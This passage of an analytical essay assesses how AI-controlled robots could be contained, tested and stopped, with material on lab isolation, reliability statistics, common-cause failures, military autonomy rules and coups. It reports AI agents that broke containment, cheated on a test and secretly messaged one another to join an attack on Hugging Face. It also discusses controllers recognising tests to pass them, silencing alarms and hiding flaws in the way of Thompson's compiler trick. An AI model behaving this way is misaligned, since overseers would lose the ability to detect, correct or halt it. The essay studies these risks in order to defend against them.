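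OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the rules adopted after the pause. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the most advanced models now train without an internet connection, behind several layers of isolation. OpenAI continually has its strongest models try to break through these layers so that staff can find the weak points first. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the training job should stop automatically.

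A new central system can also halt any research job. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that output also stops if the system breaks down. The 35 seconds begin only when a person or program decides to act, so a faster switch would not have helped much in September if people had still needed two hours to decide.

These limits apply mainly to research. Once employees use a model for work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on alignment and monitoring. Yet according to the same rules, alignment alone is not yet dependable enough to prevent harm during research. The company relaxes isolation because an isolated model cannot do the work employees want from it. Robots present the same problem, since a robot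 kept behind a fence cannot make deliveries.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers also be required to document why a training run is safe before they continue it. They would aim to produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used in other dangerous industries. OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make these arguments as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

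### Could a robot's controller stay inside a data centre?

A company can train a robot's controller in a sealed data centre with simulated robots. It cannot keep the data centre sealed once the controller operates real robots, because the controller must receive camera images from them and send them commands. A designer can still limit the connection to images in one direction and joint speeds in the other, and only to robots on a fixed list. A controller behind such a connection could not send an email or place an order directly.

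The robots themselves may widen the connection again, because a humanoid with fingers can type on any unlocked computer it can reach, plug in a cable or hold up a written message to a passer-by. People who restrict a controller's software tools therefore also have to consider what is in the room with the robot. The agents in the 2026 incidents had no hands, but some used ordinary services in ways their developers had not intended, and a robot would have many more things to misuse.

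Delays also matter more when the software can move things. At 1.5 m/s, a robot travels about 50 metres in 35 seconds and 13.5 km in two and a half hours. If the port city had taken as long as OpenAI did in September, its robots could have reached every substation before anyone stopped them.

Halting the controller stops the robots only if they are designed to stop when commands cease. A robot that has already received an hour of instructions may keep following them. The halt could also cause accidents because it would affect every robot at once, including those carrying patients. Each robot therefore needs its own emergency program and hardware timer.

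The data centre may also be hard to switch off. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers design these centres to keep working when one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them. This makes a robot service reliable, but a controller could keep running at another site after someone shuts down the first. US lawmakers have proposed a bill that would let the government order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system, but experts doubt, for the same reason, that a switch would be enough. A separate transmitter that stops the robots themselves avoids this problem.

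Another option is to run the controller inside the robot, with no network connection. An attacker who broke into one data centre could not then take over the fleet, and one robot's controller could not easily direct the others. But the robot would have to use a smaller model. Its owner could not stop it remotely without a separate radio receiver, and someone would have to visit every machine to correct a fault.

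The incidents of 2026 exposed flaws in the software containment that companies had built, including simple mistakes such as leaving a test connected to the internet. They do not show that better containment is impossible, or that a robot could get past a physical barrier. Software can copy itself and cross a network in seconds, whereas a robot has to travel, recharge and get through doors. No agent in these cases controlled a robot, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of attempts to cheat on a test, not a plan to gain lasting power over people. However, the public record includes only the breaches that somebody noticed, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover the one from January.

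## How unlikely can failure be shown to be, for one robot and for a million?

A safeguard with no known failures may be very reliable, or people may not have watched it for long enough to see one. Statisticians can calculate how much a clean record proves. The answer depends on how long the record is, whether the robots fail independently of one another, and whether an opponent is trying to make them fail.

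### What does a clean record prove?

If a robot's dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without one is e^(−λn). This probability is 5% when λn = ln 20 ≈ 3, or λ ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the robot would have less than a 5% chance of running for n hours without a dangerous failure, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate. After 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, for example, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the robot fails dangerously less than once per 1,000 hours on average.

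A common target for airliners is far stricter, at fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. At that rate, a million robots that each worked 4,000 hours a year would have about four such failures a year.

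The table gives the time without failure that would support different claims, if the robots run day and night.

| Claimed rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One robot | 1,000 robots | 1 million robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days | 3 hours |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| Below 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years | 125 days |

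Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, did a similar calculation for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and such systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

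A million robots would need only 125 days, or 3,000 hours each, to log the 3 billion hours that the strictest claim requires. But someone would have to put a million robots to work before knowing whether they were safe enough. The robots would also have to run the same software throughout, so a maker that updates them every month would never complete the 125 days. If one robot failed, the total required would rise to about 4.7 billion hours, and engineers would want to fix the fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, so engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired software for a long time.

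Finding and fixing faults also improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first and are left with the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The owner of one robot would probably never see such a fault, but it would cause an error about every four days in a fleet of a million robots each working 4,000 hours a year.

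Engineers usually have evidence besides testing, such as a simple design or long experience with similar machines. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that without such evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and only a one-in-ten chance of running for another 9,000. An engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours and then expects it to run for a million must have more or less believed this before the test. That belief needs its own justification. They find that even several kinds of evidence together fall well short of the strictest reliability targets.

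### What has Waymo's record established?

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same statistics to driverless cars. Human drivers in America were having 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that they were no worse, driverless cars would need to cover 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Since real driverless cars will have some fatal crashes, Kalra and Paddock also calculated that they would need to drive 8.8 billion miles for their death rate to be estimated to within 20%.

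Waymo runs robotaxis in several American cities. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost the first of these distances. Waymo reports that its cars were in about 180 crashes with injuries, 82% fewer than the more than 1,000 that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

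Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined about 50 million driverless miles and also found that Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers. They counted only crashes that drivers would probably have had to report to the police, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% fewer for Waymo.

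This is strong evidence that a robot can be safer than people at a difficult task in public. But Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant finding on deaths, so the evidence does not yet answer Kalra and Paddock's question. Waymo's comparison also covers only ordinary streets, since its cars have driven much less on freeways.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into freeway construction zones. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* covers the recall that followed in June. Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July, but on 5 November three cars entered a closed construction area near San Francisco. Another car tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic.

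On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. It says there were no injuries or collisions. Within days it issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*), which affected all 4,488 of its cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand.

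Waymo's good record is compatible with its recalls because, as Littlewood and Strigini warn, a program's reliability depends on where people use it. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets are little evidence of how the cars will handle closed freeway lanes. The first repair didn't solve the problem, even though Waymo knew what to look for and regulators were watching.

Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software, so many of the recorded miles may have been driven by software no longer in use. Waymo answers that most of its miles are recent and that splitting them by software version would leave too few per version for a useful comparison. It relies on a separate safety review before each release. That is a reasonable way to run a taxi service, but confidence in the newest version then depends largely on the review.

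### Why is a clean record weak evidence about a coordinated event?

Suppose a million robots work for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. If each robot fails independently, engineers have 3 billion hours of evidence. But if the failure in question is a single server ordering all the robots to block a city, engineers have only one fleet to observe, and 3,000 hours of evidence. The upper bound on the rate is then 3/3,000 per hour, or almost nine such events a year. After ten years without one, the bound would still be 0.3 a year. Lowering it to 0.001 a year would take 3,000 years without one.

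The calculation shows that a clean record cannot rule out nine takeovers a year, not that they are likely. Even so, it overstates what the record shows, because it assumes that the rate stays the same. A takeover needs a capable controller and enough robots. While either is missing, the record will be clean whatever the controller would do later. A port that has used ten robots for 50 years has therefore learned very little about what 10,000 would do.

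Engineers estimate the probability of some disasters that have never happened. For a new type of nuclear reactor, they can list the combinations of broken pumps and valves that would cause a meltdown, then combine the failure rates of those parts, which they know from other plants. A robotic takeover would involve a controller attempting to gain control, and engineers have no comparable data on how often controllers do that.

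Tests predict real use only if the machine behaves the same way in both. For years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. People had programmed the cars to do this, but a learned controller might learn to do the same in training. Either way, more tests of the same kind would produce more passes. Researchers found the Volkswagen discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads.

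An invented example shows how much less useful a test is when a controller can recognise it. In it, engineers think there is a 1% chance that a controller would work against people in real use. Such a controller would fail their test 90% of the time if it mistook the test for real work, but would always pass if it recognised the test.

| How often a bad controller recognises the test | Chance that the controller is bad, after it passes |
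|---|---|
| Never | 0.10% |
| Half the time | 0.55% |
| 99% of the time | 0.99% |

In the last case, the engineers have learned almost nothing. Repeating the test will not help much if the robot can recognize it from the same clue every time. The engineers can make tests more like real work, for instance by replaying camera images from an actual shift, but staging a convincing opportunity to take over a city is much harder.

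### When do backups fail together?

Since engineers cannot show that one safeguard will almost never fail, they often use several. This redundancy is very effective if the safeguards fail independently. Three that each fail once in 100 demands will then all fail together once in a million demands.

But suppose a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all of them, such as a power cut. The safeguards then fail together about once in a thousand demands (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001).

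| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 1,000 |

Adding safeguards beyond the second makes almost no difference, so it is better to make the existing ones more independent. If a designer gives them different power supplies and sensors, so that only one failure in a hundred has a common cause, three safeguards will fail together about once in 10,000 demands.

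The Boeing 737 MAX airliner had two sensors that measured the angle at which the wings meet the air, but on each flight a critical program called MCAS read only one of them, without using the other as a backup. MCAS pushed the nose down if the angle seemed too steep. In October 2018, the sensor it was reading on a Lion Air flight gave an angle about 20 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the aircraft crashed into the sea. The following March, a false sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

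Boeing had counted on the pilots as another safeguard, expecting them to recognise and correct the problem within seconds. But the false reading also set off several cockpit warnings, so the same fault caused the danger and distracted the pilots.

The redesigned program compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. The disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but this doesn't matter because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. A walking humanoid can't switch off its balance program, so it would need a third sensor so that it could rely on the two that agree.

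Extra copies of a program don't protect against a mistake in it, because every copy contains the same mistake. Some designers therefore have separate teams write different programs for the same job and use the answer that most of the programs give. Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each give a wrong answer once in a million runs. If their errors were independent, two or more would be wrong on the same run about three times in a trillion.

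In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same inputs. Suppose 1% of situations are hard, and two programs each fail in a random half of the hard ones but in none of the others. Each program then fails in 0.5% of all situations, and both fail together once in 400 situations, rather than the once in 40,000 expected if their failures were independent.

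A glass door can be hard for a robot to detect because cameras and laser scanners may both miss it. An ultrasonic sensor, which listens for echoes, would help more there than a second camera. Experiments have confirmed that using different designs makes systems more reliable, but nobody can measure by how much when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs fail independently.

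### What do a million robots share?

Robots of the same model usually have the same software, receive the same updates and accept the same digital keys. This matters much more for a takeover than for ordinary accidents. Suppose a company owns 1,000 robots, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of falling under an intruder's control.

If every robot has its own key, the company should expect to lose control of about one robot a year, and the chance of losing all 1,000 is about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰. If one key opens them all, the average is still one robot a year, but it comes from a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the whole fleet.

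*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports that researchers have found security flaws that affect a whole range of commercial robots. The survey also describes another maker that gives each robot its own key.

Separate keys do not protect a fleet from a bad update, because the update comes from the maker with a valid signature. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which people had to repair by hand. Makers can reduce this risk by updating a few robots first and watching for faults before updating the rest. This works well for faults that appear quickly, but it could miss a controller that deliberately behaves well until every robot has the new version.

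Remote updates also let a maker correct a flaw in a million robots overnight. Removing them would leave known faults in place for years, so it is better to prevent them only from changing the stopping function.

A shared flaw also makes it hard to decide whether to stop the whole fleet. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators around the world grounded the plane, and it stayed out of service in the United States for 20 months. Airlines managed because they had other aircraft. A hospital whose robots all came from one maker might not be able to stop them for even a day. Buying from two makers would help, unless both use the same foundation model.

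Even controllers that run separately may influence one another. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were meant to be isolated, but they had found a way to exchange messages, so the 700 that joined in do not count as 700 independent failures.

This matters for any design in which AI agents check one another. Suppose three agents must all approve an action, and each has a 2% chance of breaking the rules. If they act independently, all three break the rules once in 125,000 cases. If seeing the first agent break the rules raises the chance to 40% for each of the other two, all three do so in 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.4 of cases, or about once in 310.

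Vaid studied software agents that cheated at tasks, which is very different from seizing power. But the finding is consistent with the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's 1,200 agents joined. A designer who wants independent checks should therefore keep the checking agents from seeing one another's work, or have an ordinary program or a person do at least one of the checks.

### What if an opponent chooses the conditions?

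A failure probability is an average over the conditions that a machine is likely to meet. If condition i occurs with probability pᵢ and the safeguard fails in it with probability fᵢ, the overall probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ pᵢfᵢ.

Suppose a robot's person detector works perfectly except when low sun shines through a wet window behind someone in white clothes. If this happens in one encounter in a million, the detector's average failure rate is one in a million. An opponent who knows about the weakness can wait for a sunny morning after rain, or wet the window. The probability of failure is then close to 1, even though the detector hasn't changed, because it now depends on the largest fᵢ that the opponent can find and bring about instead of the average.

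Redundancy also protects less well against an opponent than against random failures. If three safeguards are each out of service 1% of the time, at random and independently, all three are out together one-millionth of the time. An opponent who can disable one has reason to disable the other two as well.

Security engineers try to reduce the number of successful attacks, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* that safeguards on a superintelligent system would have to stop every attack, because a single success by the system could be irreversible. They consider this impossible because every security system eventually fails ("If your security system has not failed, just wait longer"), and they cite picked locks, robbed vaults and prison escapes as examples.

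No evidence could count against that last claim, since anyone can say that a system that still works hasn't had enough time to fail. Their examples also include many failures that people contained. A prisoner who climbs the wall still has to get past the police, and most prisons keep most of their prisoners. The argument is strongest against a plan that relies on one barrier forever, and weaker against several barriers that only have to hold until people notice the attack and respond.

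Security engineers rarely try to calculate the probability of an attack by a capable opponent. They usually begin with a threat model, a description of what the opponent knows, can reach and can afford. They normally assume the opponent knows how the safeguards work, because secrets leak. Then they estimate how much effort an attack would take. A 128-bit key, for example, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer that tried a trillion every second would take an average of about 5 × 10¹⁸ years to find the right one. The estimate holds unless the opponent discovers a shortcut or steals the key.

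For physical barriers, engineers measure effort in minutes. A safe with the American rating TL-30 has withstood 30 minutes of work by expert attackers with common tools. Nobody claims that it will never open. The owner installs an alarm and makes sure that guards can arrive within half an hour. The general rule is

delay after the alarm > time needed to respond.

The same rule could protect the substations in the port city. If a steel door would hold the robots back for 40 minutes after an alarm, and a crew with a forklift can arrive in 20, the city has a margin of 20 minutes. It loses that margin if staff take two and a half hours to act, as OpenAI's did in September 2026, or if the controller can silence the alarm.

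Engineers also hire people, called a red team, to attack the system. A red team can find the wet window in a week, whereas random testing might take years. If the team finds nothing, the owner has learned that this team failed with the skills, time and tools it had, but a more capable opponent might succeed. This limitation is serious if the opponent is a controller that plans better than any human attacker, although the owner can use other AI systems in the red team.

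Some protections, such as small batteries and substation switches that work only by hand, depend less on how clever the opponent is. An opponent can still get around them, but doing so takes time and help from another machine or a person, which gives people more chances to notice.

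## Would well-designed robots stop a takeover that starts outside them?

A controller that cannot get past a robot's safeguards could hire people or use machines from a less careful maker. People could also use perfectly obedient robots to seize power for themselves. Any of these could happen even if the engineers who designed the robots did their work well.

### Does a takeover need robots at all?

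The philosopher Toby Ord thinks films have spread a misconception that an AI would need robots to take over. The people who did the most damage in history did it by using words to get others to act for them, not by being the physically strongest. Ord argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI with internet access could scatter copies of itself, raise money through cyberattacks or blackmail, and persuade people on a large scale.

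In Pinker's "brain in a vat" argument, by contrast, an AI without bodies depends on people, who can refuse to help it. If he is right, secure robots would be a real barrier, because they would leave the AI with no way to do physical work without human help.

British rule in India gives Ord's view some support. In the early twentieth century, about 1,000 senior officials of the Indian Civil Service, backed by British troops, governed some 300 million people. They could do this because Indians did most of the everyday work of government and policing. But mass refusal to cooperate helped end British rule, so power that depends on other people's cooperation is less secure than it looks.

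Helpers can also expose a plan. Suppose a takeover needs 1,000 of them, and each has a 1% chance of alerting the authorities. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If only 20 know the plan's purpose and the rest believe they work for an ordinary company, the chance rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In this invented example, hiding the purpose from most helpers matters more than how many helpers there are.

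An AI that controlled a power grid or a payment system could threaten people without any robots. Keeping that control would be harder, since electrical transformers fail and somebody has to replace them. In their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe a possible transition in which AI first directs human workers, making them more productive, and robots later replace those workers. An AI would depend on people's cooperation during the first stage but much less during the second.

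A takeover could therefore begin without robots, but it would be difficult to make permanent while people still did the essential work. Secure robots help keep it difficult, but not if the AI rents them through a company it controls, because the robots would then be obeying a paying customer. Robot makers could check who is behind a large order, as banks check who owns an account, and limit how many robots a new customer can run.

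### What if people use the robots to seize power?

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, also from 2025, Davidson, Hadshar and Lukas Finnveden argue that a small group could use AI to take over a country. Coups have always needed many people's cooperation. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. A robot unit that obeyed every authorised order would have attacked, but Alpha's members refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

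The three authors worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that someone built in, and a few people having sole access to the most capable systems. Such a coup is not strictly a robotic takeover, because people remain in charge, but the difference may not matter much to people outside the group.

Today's robots could not replace an army, and plotters would still need mechanics, fuel and the support of rival military units, so a coup using robots is unlikely soon. These limits are less reassuring for later decades, because armies want machines that need fewer people.

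Making robots more obedient does not stop a takeover that starts outside them, and may make one easier. Designers could have robots refuse openly unlawful orders, but a robot that judges the law for itself might judge it wrongly. It is safer to let a robot refuse only by stopping. Designers can also require keys from two separate institutions, such as the army and a court, before a large group of armed robots can operate inside the country. Neither measure helps much if the plotters control the company that writes the software, unless outsiders can inspect the software.

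### Can safe robots protect people from unsafe ones?

An owner can change a robot after buying it. Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 classification of the ways AI could become dangerous includes deliberate changes after release. Soldiers in Ukraine, for example, have turned ordinary camera drones into weapons. No maker can fully prevent such changes, because someone with tools and enough time can replace the whole controller.

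Design can still determine how much work each change takes. If removing the safeguards requires five hours at a workbench, altering 20,000 robots takes 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of work for one person. If a stolen password is enough, one message can alter them all. Preventing remote changes therefore protects better against a takeover than making a single robot impossible to open.

Some makers may never fit the safeguards. In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues list competition between companies and between armies among the main dangers. If a takeover needed 100,000 robots, that would be only 2% of the five million now working in factories, so securing 95% of the world's robots would not be enough.

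Defenders of good design reply that people could use safe machines against dangerous ones. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva made this argument in their 2000 review of *March of the Machines*, in which the engineer Kevin Warwick predicted that robots would take over. LeCun has suggested something similar. This would work if there were enough safe machines nearby, but equipping robots to fight other robots also gives whoever controls them more dangerous abilities. Doors, chargers and substations that reject unknown machines would protect people without adding those abilities.

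AI systems may also design the robots. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson explained how a tool could put a hidden flaw into everything it builds:

1. A compiler turns the code that programmers write into instructions a computer can run. Thompson imagined a compiler that adds a secret password whenever it compiles a login program.
2. He then had the compiler recognise when it was compiling a new version of itself, and add both tricks to that version.
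3. Programmers could now delete every trace of the tricks from the compiler's written code. The next compiler would still contain them.

An AI that designs robots could hide a flaw in the stopping function in the same way. David Wheeler later showed how to detect Thompson's trick by using a second, independent compiler and comparing the results. Robot makers could similarly use another company's tools to rebuild and check the safety software. They can also accept a proof from an AI they distrust if a simple program checks it.

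AI could also build robots quickly. A fleet that doubled every year would grow from 10,000 to about 10 million in ten years. Sceptics point to the mines, chip factories and permits that such growth would need. People can still refuse to run the mines and factories or grant the permits, at least until robots do that work too.

### What if every machine works as intended?

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper, that people could lose control without any AI trying to take it. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do that work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and no single step in that change has to look dangerous.

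Suppose the port city has 200 electricians who can run its substations by hand, and it needs at least 60 of them in an emergency. The robots do the work well, so the city trains no one new, and 5% of the electricians leave each year. After n years, 200 × 0.95ⁿ remain, which falls below 60 in year 24. From then on, the city could no longer recover quickly if it lost control of the robots, even though every robot has passed every inspection and there have been no incidents.

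Critics of the general idea reply that people would still own the machines and could still vote. In a 1997 review of Warwick's book, John Durant wrote that "we use the machines; they don't use us". Machines that did what people wanted might also warn them about their growing dependence. These replies are reasonable as long as people can still act on the warnings, but a city without electricians could not carry out a vote to dismiss its robots.

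Robot designers can fit manual controls, publish repair instructions, and build robots that work alongside trained staff instead of replacing them. But the buyer decides whether to keep the staff, and has a financial reason not to.

### Why can't a military robot simply stop?

The EU's machinery rules exclude weapons, and the usual methods of machine safety do not suit them well. Engineers can make a factory arm safer by preventing malfunctions, but an attack drone harms people when it works as intended. Shutting down a weapon can also be dangerous, because a ship's crew may die if its automatic gun loses power during a missile attack.

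A civilian robot can stop when it loses its radio signal, but if an army's robots did this, an enemy could stop them all by jamming the signal. Designers have several alternatives, each with a weakness.

| What the robot does when it loses contact | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stops or lands | People can always halt it by cutting the signal | An enemy can too, and may capture it |
| Returns to base | The army keeps the robot | An enemy can interrupt every mission or send false position signals |
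| Attacks the target a person chose | Jamming in the last few kilometres does not save the target | Nobody can cancel the attack |
| Finds its own targets | It can work for hours without contact | Nobody can correct its mistakes |

A drone that loses contact 3 km from its target while flying at 30 m/s will fly alone for 100 seconds. If a school bus pulls up beside the target in that time, the operator cannot call the drone back.

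*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the radio link the critical weakness of today's drones. Drones now carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and a single small attack drone may need a team of three to six people. Armies therefore have reason to give drones more independence, both to withstand jamming of the radio link and to reduce crew sizes. Warwick predicted this kind of pressure in 1997.

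Sources disagree about how autonomous weapons have become. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is routine in Ukraine, but that nobody has fielded a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself when given only a general goal. Russia's V2U comes closest. According to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine and Gaza. Campaigners believe that killer robots have already been tested or used in combat in both wars. Some of this disagreement is about terminology, because countries have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

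Engineers can keep some control without giving an enemy an off switch. Both armies in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which radio jamming cannot affect, although the fibre limits their range and can snag. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s. Their designers faced a similar conflict, because the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise.

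A designer could also give a drone's weapon a permit that expires. Suppose a person at the launch site issues one for 30 minutes, using a key the controller cannot copy. Five minutes of jamming would then have no effect. A controller that turned against its own side could still do great harm, since the drone can fly 54 km in 30 minutes, but it could not keep fighting for weeks.

International law already contains a rule of this kind. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to switch themselves off, with no more than one in a thousand still working after 120 days. The usual mechanism is a battery that runs down, so the shutdown does not depend on a signal or a controller's judgement.

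Expiring permits would not stop military robots from blocking roads or guarding a power station without firing.

### What do the American rules require?

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not have to approve each attack. An official quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023 confirmed that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

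Several of its technical requirements would make a takeover harder:

- Testers must try a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts.
- A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. Otherwise it must break off or ask the operator.
- It must have protection against tampering and hacking, in proportion to the damage that interference could cause.
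- People must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the armed forces use it. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. Some weapons are exempt, including those that choose targets only with an operator and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons.

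The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed robots, yet unarmed robots that carried an army's fuel and ammunition could paralyse it by stopping. CSIS also points out that people usually apply the rules to the drone and overlook the software that picks targets for many drones at once, and it recommends that the definition include this software. That would also make the directive more useful against a takeover, because a takeover would depend more on the software in command than on any one weapon.

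Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons they had reviewed. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Congress has since passed a provision on notification when the department waives the rules (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

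On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days to update the directive and requires a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide. Gallego (2026), a US senator, had asked the department how it would prevent friendly fire, and warned that foreign opponents might trigger incidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

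The same memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or substantially change an AI system the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. This is sensible in war, because enemy hackers could target a supplier's remote off switch. But it also means the maker cannot act as an independent check if a government faction misuses the weapons or the government fails to notice that a controller is misbehaving.

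Companies have tried to set limits by contract instead. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes as unprecedented coercive action against the company.

The Senate committee's draft defence bill, finished on 10 June, would put more of the rules into law. It would require that operators be able to intervene, end an attack and take manual control, and that each system record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence about robots in general. The draft forbids AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. It also urges the department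 to use autonomous systems as widely as possible. The Arms Control Association points out that the Pentagon's proposed budget would cut two-thirds of the funding for the office that is supposed to test those systems.

The US armed forces are bringing their drones together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new Autonomous Warfare Command should begin operating by 1 October 2027, and that the Pentagon plans to propose its first commander by 7 January. CSIS wants common software that can direct any drone from any service and handle millions of data feeds. Such software would help an army, but also a hostile controller, because either could use it to direct drones from every service. If the command adopts the software, engineers could divide it into parts that cannot give orders to one another's drones,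 though the drones would then cooperate less well.

### Where do the UN talks stand?

A treaty could set limits that no army would accept on its own. The UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* that the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons will keep talking until 2028. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, but their decision does not mention making it legally binding.

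The convention works by consensus, so one country can stop a decision. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Diplomats told reporters that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. At least 50 countries had wanted a strict timetable for such rules, according to NPR. The Red Cross had wanted one too, and it doubts that a machine can recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender.

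Countries have reached agreement under this convention before, as in 1995, when they banned blinding lasers. Countries that wanted a full ban on landmines gave up on consensus and wrote their own treaty. Countries could write a separate treaty again, but those with the most advanced military robots would probably stay out.

Even a binding treaty might do little to stop a takeover, because the talks concern the laws of war, which protect civilians and wounded soldiers from particular attacks. A rule that a person must approve each target would help. A limit on how many weapons one controller may command would help more, but the talks do not focus on that.

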